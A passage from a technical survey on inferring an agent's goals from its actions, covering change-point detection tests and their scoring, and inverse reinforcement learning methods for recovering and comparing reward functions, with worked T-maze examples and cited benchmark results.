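An observer who sees several episodes can also use them to choose which kind of goal to assume. Baker and colleagues calculated the probability of all the paths in an experiment under each model. In the online task, the switching model gave the paths the highest log probability, −642, compared with −652 for the subgoal model and −774 for the fixed-goal model. In the third experiment, where figures kept passing through the same square, the log probability was −237 under the subgoal model and −294 under the switching model. Each time, the model that best explained the paths also best matched people's judgements.

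## Detecting the moment a goal changed

An observer can be right about the agent's current goal most of the time and still be no help in finding when the goal changed. In the T-maze, the last-move rule is right about the current goal at 80 per cent of corridor steps. But its answer changes whenever two successive steps point in different directions, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Over 20 corridor steps towards a fixed goal, its answer therefore switches about six times. Finding the time of a change is the subject of change-point detection, a branch of statistics with its own tests and scores.

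### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control. Suppose the observer knows that the agent's goal is R and wants to know as soon as it becomes L. After each action, the observer updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[P(a_t | s_{t−1}, L) / P(a_t | s_{t−1}, R)]).

The observer raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. The total never falls below zero, so this observer, unlike the fixed-goal observer, doesn't accumulate old evidence for R.

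Each corridor step in the T-maze changes the odds by a factor of 4. Using logarithms to base 4, the observer adds 1 to a running total for each left step and subtracts 1 for each right step, but never lets the total fall below 0. Steps up the stem leave it unchanged. If the agent takes three corridor steps to the right and then four to the left, the total runs 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, and an alarm set at 2 sounds on the second left step. The observer estimates that the goal changed when the total was last 0, which in this example is correctly just after the third corridor step.

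How often does the alarm sound by mistake? While the goal is still R, a left step has probability 0.2, so the total takes 1 / 0.2 = 5 steps on average to climb from 0 to 1. Let c be the average time to climb from 1 to 2. The agent takes one step, and with probability 0.8 it sends the total back to 0, from where the total has to make both climbs again:

c = 1 + 0.8 × (5 + c), so c = 25.

A false alarm at 2 therefore comes after 5 + 25 = 30 steps on average. The climb from 2 to 3 takes an average of c steps, where c = 1 + 0.8 × (25 + c). This gives c = 105, so a false alarm at 3 comes after 30 + 105 = 135 steps on average.

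After a real switch, left steps have probability 0.8, so the same reasoning applies with the probabilities swapped. The climb from 0 to 1 takes an average of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 steps. The climb from 1 to 2 takes an average of c steps, where c = 1 + 0.2 × (1.25 + c), which gives c = 1.56. The climb from 2 to 3 takes an average of 1.64 steps.

| Alarm level | Average steps to a false alarm | Average steps to detect a switch |
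|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |

From level 2 upwards, raising the alarm level by one makes false alarms at least four times rarer and takes less than two extra steps. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) applies the same kind of calculation to sensors under attack, treating the total as a Markov chain that ends when it reaches the alarm level.

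The detection times assume that the total is at zero when the goal changes, which is the least favourable case. If a mistaken left step has just raised it to 1, an alarm at 2 takes only 1.6 steps. Gary Lorden judged tests by this worst case, and proved in 1971 that the cumulative-sum test is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare (his work is reviewed in Bartroff and Tartakovsky's *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) uses another criterion, the average delay when the change comes only after a long wait, and finds that a test which adds up the evidence for every possible time of change does better.

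A detector that averages 30 steps to a false alarm can still raise one in an episode with ten corridor steps, because the time to a false alarm varies widely. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that this time roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of a false alarm within ten steps is about 1 − exp(−10/30), or 28 per cent. The exact chance is 27 per cent, or 6 per cent with the alarm set at 3.

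### When the new goal is unknown

The cumulative-sum test compares one known goal with another. With 24 destinations, an observer would need a separate total for each of the 23 alternatives, and every total could raise false alarms of its own. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by tracking the run length, which is the number of steps since the last change. The observer keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all after each action:

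1. For each run length, it takes the probability it gave that run length before the action and multiplies it by the probability of the new action, given only the earlier actions in that run.
2. It multiplies each result by 1 − H, where H is the probability of a change, and moves it to a run length one step longer.
3. It also multiplies each result by H and adds these products together, which gives the probability that the run has just ended and the run length is zero.
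4. It rescales everything to sum to one.

After a change, the method draws the new run's properties afresh from a prior, so nobody has to specify the new goal in advance. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) points out that the calculation is essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, with the run length as the hidden state. H can also depend on the run length, which suits an agent that becomes more likely to give up a goal the longer it has pursued it.

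An observer of the T-maze who knows neither the goals nor the agent's reliability can estimate the share of left steps in the current run. After k left steps in a run of r, the observer gives the next left step a probability of (k + 1) / (r + 2). After ten steps to the right, a left step has probability 1/12 if the run continues and 1/2 if a new run has begun. For a second left step, the probabilities are 2/13 and 2/3. The two left steps together are therefore 26 times as likely if a new run has begun. With H = 0.05, the prior odds of a change just before these steps were 1 to 19, so a change there is now slightly more likely than no change.

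If the agent had taken only three steps to the right beforehand, the same observer would need five left steps to reach that point. An observer that knew both goals and the reliability of 0.8 would need three left steps in either case. The first observer needs fewer left steps after the long walk only because seeing ten steps to the right in a row led it to underestimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

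Adams and MacKay tested their method on oil well measurements, share prices and dates of mining disasters, where the task is to detect a change in the data itself. An agent's movements, however, can change while its goal stays the same. An agent bound for R walks up the stem and then turns right at the junction, where a detector that uses only directions would report a change. The observer therefore has to calculate each action's probability from the agent's position and possible goals, as in inverse planning. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) divides robot demonstrations wherever the pattern of motion changes, which separates the stages of parking a car but doesn't establish that each stage had a different goal.

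In *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters*, Jarboui and Perchet (2021) estimate the agent's behaviour before and after the change while the test is running. They estimate the new behaviour mainly from recent observations and the old behaviour from older ones. When they used the method to track an agent's changes of task from its actions, random actions caused spurious peaks.

### Scoring the alarms

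Neither detection delay nor the number of false alarms means much alone, because an observer can avoid delay by raising an alarm at every step, or avoid false alarms by never raising one. Jarboui and Perchet describe the usual ways to pair the two measures. One combines the probability that the alarm comes before the change with the average delay when it doesn't. Another combines the false alarm rate when the goal never changes with the worst-case delay.

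Average delay leaves out switches that the observer never detects. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) therefore counts missed changes separately, and uses some test cases with a change and some without. The proportion of cases with a change affects precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose an observer watches ten corridor steps in each episode with its alarm set at 2, and in some episodes the goal changes just before the first step. The alarm sounds in almost every episode with a switch and in 27 per cent of the others. If half the episodes contain a switch, 79 per cent of the alarms are correct, but if only one in ten does, the figure falls to 29 per cent.

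Precision is usually reported with recall, the share of real switches that the observer finds, or with the F1 score, which combines the two. All three require a tolerance window, which sets how far an alarm can be from a switch and still count as correct. The choice of window can change which observer scores higher. Suppose the agent takes ten corridor steps with goal R, then changes its goal to L, and only the first alarm counts.

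| Alarm level | Alarm before the switch (%) | Alarm within 3 steps after it (%) | Alarm within 5 steps after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 6 | 52 | 77 |

The alarm at 2 is better with a window of three steps, and the alarm at 3 is better with a window of five. Many papers also let the window include steps before the switch. This makes sense for a method that estimates the time of the change from the whole sequence, since its estimate can be too early or too late, but with an online alarm it counts lucky false alarms as successes. In 14 per cent of these episodes, the alarm at 2 sounds by mistake during the five steps before the switch, and a two-sided window would count it as a success.

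*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors' scores depended heavily on how close to the switch a detection had to be to count. In its simulation, a robot arm shares a table with another arm that switches its type of behaviour partway through, for instance from helping to blocking. With a window of five steps either way, every detector found every switch. With three steps, the detectors found between 30 and 86 per cent, and a Bayesian observer based on inverse planning came last. The figures are not quite consistent, because a quarter of one network's detections took six steps or more, which is impossible if it found every switch within five. Even so, the wider window was too wide to compare the methods, since they all scored 100 per cent.

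A five-step window for detecting a change is common, sometimes because earlier work used it. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), for example, adopts it "following prior work". In a maze, five steps may be half an episode. A designer can choose a better window by calculating how long an ideal observer would need to detect the change.

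Another kind of score measures how well the reported segments overlap the real ones. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) use the covering score. For each real segment, it takes the reported segment that fits best and divides the number of steps they share by the number of steps in at least one of them. It then averages these values, weighting each by the length of the real segment. The table shows three answers for a walk of 20 steps with a switch after step 10.

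| Switches reported after step | F1, window of 5 | F1, window of 2 | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

F1 with the wide window rates the late answer higher, while the other two scores rate the exact answer with a false alarm higher. In *TSB-SEG*, Chavelli, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise F1 because a shift of one step can turn a perfect score into zero. They also object that covering hardly penalises an observer for cutting a sequence into too many pieces. To remedy the second problem, they calculate covering in both directions, from real segments to reported ones and back, and combine the results.

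An observer that never reports a switch can still get a high F1 score. Van den Burg and Williams count the start of every sequence as a change that every method detects, which avoids dividing by zero. Under that rule, the silent observer in the table would have an F1 of 0.67 instead of 0. Its average F1 would be 0.83 in a benchmark where half the episodes have one switch and the rest have none.

### What the published comparisons found

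Van den Burg and Williams had five people mark the changes in each of 37 real data series, and compared 13 detection methods with a baseline that never reports a change. They ran each method with its default settings and then with the settings that gave the best score on each series. The table shows some of the results for series with a single variable.

| Method | F1, default | F1, tuned | Covering, default | Covering, tuned |
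|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Robust optimal partitioning | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| No change ever | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Binary segmentation splits the series at the best single point and then splits each part the same way. Robust optimal partitioning searches for the best set of splits while limiting the influence of outliers. With default settings, no method did significantly better than a baseline that never reports a change. Tuning raised robust partitioning from well below that baseline to a tie for the highest covering score, and gave Adams and MacKay's method the highest F1. Tuning changed the ranking of the methods more than the choice of score did.

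The tuned figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the settings using the correct answers. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, tuned 12 methods the same way on measurements of software speed, which raised the average F1 from 0.70 to 0.90 and one method's precision from 3 to 86 per cent. They also point out that F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, while engineers at the database company MongoDB accept more false alarms because a missed slowdown is worse for them.

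Chavelli and colleagues tested 26 methods on 592 series, choosing one group of settings for each dataset rather than for each series. ClaSP had the highest average score and was the outright best method on 18 per cent of the series, more than any other, but it ranked in the bottom half on 39 per cent. Three simpler methods had better average ranks.

None of these series records an agent pursuing a goal, and nearly all the methods see the whole series before they answer, so the methods that score best on them may not be the best at detecting goal switches. Unlike these researchers, a designer who simulates behaviour can generate any number of extra episodes for tuning and leave the test episodes untouched.

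### Switches that leave no trace

If the goal changes from R to L while the agent is on the stem, no observer can detect it. The agent has taken no step that favours R, so an agent that wanted L from the start would be equally likely to produce the same trajectory. If the designer places the switch at random after one of the first ten steps, and three of those steps are on the stem, an observer can find at most 70 per cent of the switches without guessing. The designer should leave the other 30 per cent out of the recall figure or report them separately.

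Other switches become visible in behaviour only after a delay. In a demonstration by Ghose and colleagues, a person started on a berry smoothie and then decided to make a fruit parfait. The recipes share ingredients, and the robot recognised the change when the person put the yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. Ghose and colleagues call an action that fits only a few of the possible goals a differentiating action. In their simulations, however, they measure the time from the switch to the first correct guess, which includes both the wait for a differentiating action and the time the observer takes to infer the new goal from it.

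A designer can measure the observer alone by counting the delay from the first informative step, which is the first step after the switch at which the old and new goals give the agent's actions different probabilities. The simulator can calculate this step for every episode. Suppose a cook changes recipe, takes two steps that both recipes share, and then takes one that only the new recipe includes. An observer that detects the change at that third step has a delay of three steps counted from the switch and one counted from the first informative step. A benchmark should report both, because the delay from the switch still matters for a robot that has to act in time.

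Some pairs of goals also take longer to tell apart than others. Naik and colleagues found that detectors had the most trouble when the other arm changed from helping to competing, because helping and competing arms approach the object in a similar way.

### Changes that look like goal switches

A change-point detector responds to changes in behaviour, whatever the cause. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies a version of Adams and MacKay's method to changes in the environment. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), agents may also change because they learn and adapt. A benchmark therefore needs control episodes in which something other than the goal changes.

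Suppose a passage outside the T-maze connects its two ends, so an agent can also reach R by going left past L and through the passage. The agent is walking right when a gate closes ahead of it, so it turns back and takes the long way. An observer that still uses the old map will treat every left step as evidence for L. If it updates the map, a left step will fit both goals equally well, and the observer's total will stay at zero.

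A change in skill looks different. If the agent's reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, it steps left half the time even though it still wants R. On average, the climb from 0 to 1 then takes 2 steps, the climb from 1 to 2 takes 4, and the climb from 2 to 3 takes 6. The table compares these cases for an observer that doesn't know about the gate or the loss of skill.

| What changes | Average steps to an alarm at 2 | Average steps to an alarm at 3 |
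|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 135 |
| The goal, from R to L | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The map: a gate closes the way to R | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The agent's reliability, from 0.8 to 0.5 | 6 | 12 |

Raising the alarm threshold doesn't prevent false alarms, because an alarm set at 3 still sounds after 12 steps when only the agent's skill has changed. The observer has to compare a goal switch with other explanations, such as a loss of skill. Each step to the left is 1.6 times as likely after a switch as after a loss of skill, so five in a row favour a switch by about 10 to 1.

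Naik and colleagues' second test, set in a simulated kitchen, includes partners that are reliable, lazy, erratic or sabotaging. A partner that goes from reliable to erratic has mostly lost skill, while one that turns to sabotage has a new aim, so a single detection rate across all changes cannot show whether a detector distinguishes the two. When several agents interact, a change in one agent's behaviour may also be caused by another agent. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one agent's change of policy can alter the others' observations and rewards.

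Simulated agents can also become clumsy for a while after a goal switch, and an observer might detect the clumsiness instead of the new goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a way to check for this. Its researchers changed an agent's goal a third of the way through each of 500 games, although the agent had trained with only one goal per episode. They compared its score after the change with its score when its memory was also reset at that moment, and the two were almost the same.

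Changes of belief are the hardest controls to score. If the agent in the T-maze wrongly comes to believe that a gate has closed, it turns left as it would after a real closure, but the observer sees no gate. Its steps match those of an agent that now wants L, until it walks past L towards R. Doering and colleagues' simulator includes false beliefs but keeps them fixed during a walk, so it would need a change to produce such episodes. An alarm before the agent passes L is a reasonable mistake, and a fair score would compare it with what an ideal observer would conclude from the same steps. Once the agent has passed L, the observer should withdraw the alarm.

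## Recovering reward functions instead of goal labels

Suppose an observer correctly says that the agent in the T-maze wants L, and the designer then walls off the left arm. The observer can't predict from the label L whether the agent will now go to R or stay at the start, but can predict this from a reward function, because it gives every place a value. The observer also doesn't have to choose from a list of candidate goals, since a reward function can assign any numbers to states.

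A reward function is harder to check than a goal label, which is either right or wrong. Very different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so a benchmark designer can't just compare the observer's reward values with the true ones.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The most widely used method assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus in each state is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting agent is Boltzmann-rational. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, build on the method, which in its basic form works as follows:

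1. The observer starts with a guess at the reward r(s) of every state, for instance zero everywhere.
2. It computes what each action is worth under that guess, by repeating two updates until the numbers settle: Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where the second sum runs over the actions.
3. It turns these values into a policy, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
4. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that this policy gives to the agent's observed actions.
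5. It changes each reward slightly in the direction that raises this total, and goes back to step 2 until the total stops rising.

The policy in step 3 has no separate β because larger rewards already make the agent more reliable.

Suppose the turn at the junction is the agent's only choice in the T-maze, and it turns left in eight walks out of ten. With both rewards at zero, the policy predicts five left turns, three fewer than observed, so the observer raises the reward for left and lowers the reward for right. If it moves each by a tenth of the discrepancy, the rewards become 0.3 and −0.3, and the predicted probability of a left turn rises to 0.65. The process stops at about 0.69 and −0.69, where the policy predicts eight left turns. If the observer had started with both rewards at 5, it would have stopped at 5.69 and 4.31, which fit the walks equally well.

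### Different rewards, same behaviour

An endless version of the T-maze shows how much two equivalent reward functions can differ. The agent earns 1 for each step on which it arrives at L or stays there, and nothing elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its best plan is to go to L and stay there. Three changes to the rewards leave that plan the best.

- **Adding a constant.** If every step earns 5 more, the total rises by 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 whatever the agent does.
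- **Rescaling.** If every reward is three times as large, so is the total for every plan.
- **Potential shaping.** The designer picks any number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole walk these additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

Potential shaping can make a reward function look like its opposite. Let Φ be 10 at R and zero everywhere else. Entering R then gives a reward of 9, compared with 1 for entering L. But each further step at R gives −1, and leaving gives −10. The discounted penalties for staying at R forever add up to exactly the 9 gained by entering, so L is still the better place to go.

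The first two changes can alter an agent's behaviour. In a maze where the episode ends at the goal and each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 to every step's reward would make the agent wander for ever. Rescaling preserves the best behaviour but not the behaviour of an agent that makes mistakes. If such an agent has odds of 4 to 1 of choosing correctly in a single decision, doubling the rewards makes the odds 16 to 1.

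Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for every reward function that explains a given maximum-entropy policy. For a reward that doesn't change over time, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ν(s′),

where ν can be any function of the state. Setting ν to zero gives the simplest case, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. An agent that steps towards L with probability 0.8 would then "earn" −0.22 for each step left and −1.61 for each step right. This reward fits perfectly and explains nothing. If the designer swapped L and R, it would still send the agent left.

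Methods narrow the choice of reward function by making further assumptions. Many require the reward to depend only on the state, which usually excludes rewards given simply for taking the actions the agent took. Ng and Russell's original method selects the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the next-best alternative by the widest margin.

Some of the ambiguity arises because the observer has seen the agent in only some situations. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, an agent trained on either reward chooses A. If A becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the learned reward chooses C, the user's last choice. Watching the agent in other environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity.

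### Reward or irrationality?

More environments don't help if the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and that includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

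For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. An agent that always turns left at the junction may want L and act rationally, or it may want R and always choose the worst available action. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour in every maze, so no number of mazes would distinguish these two explanations.

One might hope to rule out the second explanation for being far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't do this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, since the pair has to reproduce it. Some useless pairs are almost that simple:

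- a planner that turns left whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does.

A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases takes a longer program than any of these. Reversing the sign of both parts of that account adds only a few lines, so the opposite of the person's wishes is about as simple as the wishes themselves. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so the argument isn't a complete proof. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but nobody has precisely defined "reasonable".

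The observer therefore needs information or assumptions beyond the behaviour itself. One option is to assume a particular family of planners. Maximum-entropy methods do this, and so do models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards. Another is to learn the planner from tasks in which the reward is already known, as an observer could with the T-maze agent that habitually looks into the right arm first. Armstrong and Mindermann favour normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a reasonable wish. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

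The problem is easy to miss in a benchmark because the observer often assumes the same planner that the designer wrote for the agent, as SIPS did in most of its tests. A high score therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent whose planner nobody wrote.

### How far apart are two reward functions?

Expected value difference (EVD) compares rewards by the behaviour they lead to. It measures how much less a policy computed for the learned reward earns than the observed agent's policy, with both scored under the true reward. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, average the squared difference over states, while Sheng and colleagues average the absolute difference, so their EVD figures are not comparable.

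Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, compares the rewards directly. It first cancels any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

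If the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, EPIC's adjustment just subtracts a constant, so EPIC can be computed from the correlation between the original rewards alone. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut for tasks with a single goal state.

Suppose an agent in the T-maze can end up at L, at R or back at the start, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0. The next table scores five learned reward functions, ignoring travel time and giving the three places equal weight in EPIC. The middle columns show how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on each learned function.

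| Learned values of L, R, start | Loss, all places open | Loss, left arm closed | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 9, 10, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The reward that undervalues R gets a perfect EVD score in the open maze but fails as soon as the left arm closes. EPIC places it further from the true reward than the one that slightly overvalues R, although that overvaluation leads to a loss of 5 in the open maze. EVD measures the loss in one particular maze, so it misses any error that doesn't affect behaviour there. It can also be high when the reward is correct, if the program that computes the policy fails. EPIC doesn't depend on how the maze works, so it can't show which errors will matter in it.

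EPIC also depends on its coverage distribution. If the distribution leaves out the start, only the values of L and R count. The reward of 10, 0 and 5 then has a distance of 0 from the true reward, because both rank L above R.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss even in environments with different dynamics. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution gives less weight to the transitions that the best policies make. With uniform coverage of a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, K could be as large as 3,125, so the bound is weak unless D is tiny.

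Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the kind of loss they consider most relevant, which covers all pairs of policies and not only optimal ones. Their own family of measures has both. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. It removes potential shaping, along with any changes that leave the average reward for each action in each state the same.
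2. It divides each reward function by its size, which removes the scale.
3. It measures the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. To achieve this, STARC has to use the environment's transition rule, so the result applies only to that environment. In a T-maze whose right arm is closed, the value of R does not affect the distance. A benchmark that tests whether a reward will transfer therefore has to compute STARC again in each new maze. No measure could avoid this and keep the lower limit. Gleave and colleagues point out that in an environment that moves the agent at random whatever it does, every reward function leads to the same return, so even a completely wrong one does not reduce the return.

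### Rewards that fit and still mislead

Gleave and colleagues tested the connection between distance and behaviour in a maze where a moving point has to get round a wall. They learned rewards with four methods, then trained new agents on each reward, once in the same maze and once with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward called Mirage by hand. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

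| Reward function | EPIC, random movement | EPIC, random and expert movement | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
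| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

When the coverage distribution comes from random movement, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, because random movement rarely reaches the spot where Mirage is wrong. Yet agents trained on Mirage do about as badly as any in the table. Adding an expert's movements to the distribution helps because the expert gets round the wall and the random moves then explore the far side.

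AIRL failed in a more common way. The policies it trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly. Apparently the rewards were adequate for the moves that AIRL's own policy made but wrong for the moves an untrained agent makes. A designer who tested only the policy would have concluded that AIRL had recovered the reward.

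EPIC has a related weakness. It averages over pairs of states drawn independently, which in the T-maze would include a jump from the start straight to R. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward has never been trained on such transitions and may give inaccurate values for them. EPIC's distance can then reflect errors on moves that no agent could make.

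Shehab and colleagues tested transfer with rewards that change over time. They learned rewards in an open 5-by-5 grid, computed the best policies for them in two altered grids, and measured how well those policies predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. In the grid with added barriers, their own method's average log-likelihood was −1.252, close to the −1.250 of the true reward. Two older methods scored −1.324 and −1.355, both worse than the −1.285 from reusing the agent's old policy without inferring a reward.

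### When the reward changes during an episode

An agent that walks to R for a key and then goes to L crosses the right arm twice, in opposite directions. No fixed reward on the cells explains both crossings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) explains such walks with a series of subgoals, each a reward at a single cell. Such a subgoal is much like a goal label. The methods below allow each reward to assign a value to every cell in the maze.

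Ashwood and colleagues assume that the reward changes smoothly. Their dynamic inverse reinforcement learning builds it from a few fixed maps, such as one with water and one with home, and lets the weight of each map drift:

r_t(s) = Σ α_{k,t} u_k(s), with α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + a small random change.

Here u_k is map k and α_{k,t} is its weight at step t. In a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps, two maps and their weights need 150 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every cell and step would need 1,250. The method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights. From 160 simulated walks, it recovered both accurately after the researchers corrected for differences in scale and added constants.

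Zhu and colleagues argue that animals switch suddenly between distinct intentions. Their hierarchical inverse Q-learning gives each intention its own reward function and assumes that the intention follows a Markov chain, as in the switching observers described earlier, but here the rewards and switch rates are also unknown. The method fits them by expectation-maximisation. It estimates the probability of each intention at every step with a forward and a backward pass, refits each reward to the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the method can refit each reward by solving a set of linear equations instead of using gradient ascent.

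SWIRL, introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds two kinds of dependence. The chance of a switch can depend on where the agent is, so that an animal may lose interest in water once it reaches it. The reward can also depend on the last few places the agent visited. Ke and colleagues simulated an agent that could drink only once per visit, so it had a reason to leave as soon as it drank. Only the full version of SWIRL recovered both reward maps accurately. Versions without the dependence on location were also less accurate at identifying when the agent was seeking water and when it was heading home.

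SWIRL needs a lot of computation to track recent places, because it treats every combination of them as a separate state. In a maze with 127 places, tracking two of them gives 16,129 combinations. PRISM, which Sheng and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the combinations with a small recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps.

| Method | How the reward changes | What a switch can depend on |
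|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Gradually | The time step |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Suddenly | The current intention |
| SWIRL | Suddenly | The current intention and place |
| PRISM | Suddenly | Anything the network retains from the episode so far |

### PRISM and the frustrated agent

PRISM repeats four steps until its estimates settle:

1. The network reads the states and actions in order and gives each intention a weight at every step.
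2. The program multiplies each weight by the probability that the intention's current policy gives to the observed action, and rescales the products to sum to one.
3. It trains the network to produce weights closer to these results.
4. It refits each intention's reward with the linear equations from hierarchical inverse Q-learning, counting every step in proportion to its result from step 2.

Suppose the network gives R a weight of 0.9 and L a weight of 0.1, and the agent then steps left. Multiplying each weight by the likelihood of that step gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for R and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for L, so R's share falls to 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69. The recurrent version makes no backward pass, so later steps don't revise this figure as they would in a hidden Markov model.

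The main test with known rewards is the frustrated agent mentioned earlier. It moves about a 5-by-5 grid, where each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time. It has one policy for reaching the far corner and another for giving up and returning to the start. At each barrier, its chance of switching policies is min(0.15c, 0.9), where c is a hidden count of the barriers it has run into since its last switch. The chance that it doesn't switch at any of the first three barriers is 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.55, or about 33 per cent. A Markov chain over intentions can't represent this counter, because the chance of a switch depends on how many barriers the agent has already run into.

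Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories and compared PRISM with four other methods, three of which assume a single reward. PRISM predicted held-out actions best, with hierarchical inverse Q-learning close behind. The table gives the expected value difference, where lower is better.

| Method | Reward functions | Reaching the corner | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
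| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Linear equations, one reward | 1 | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

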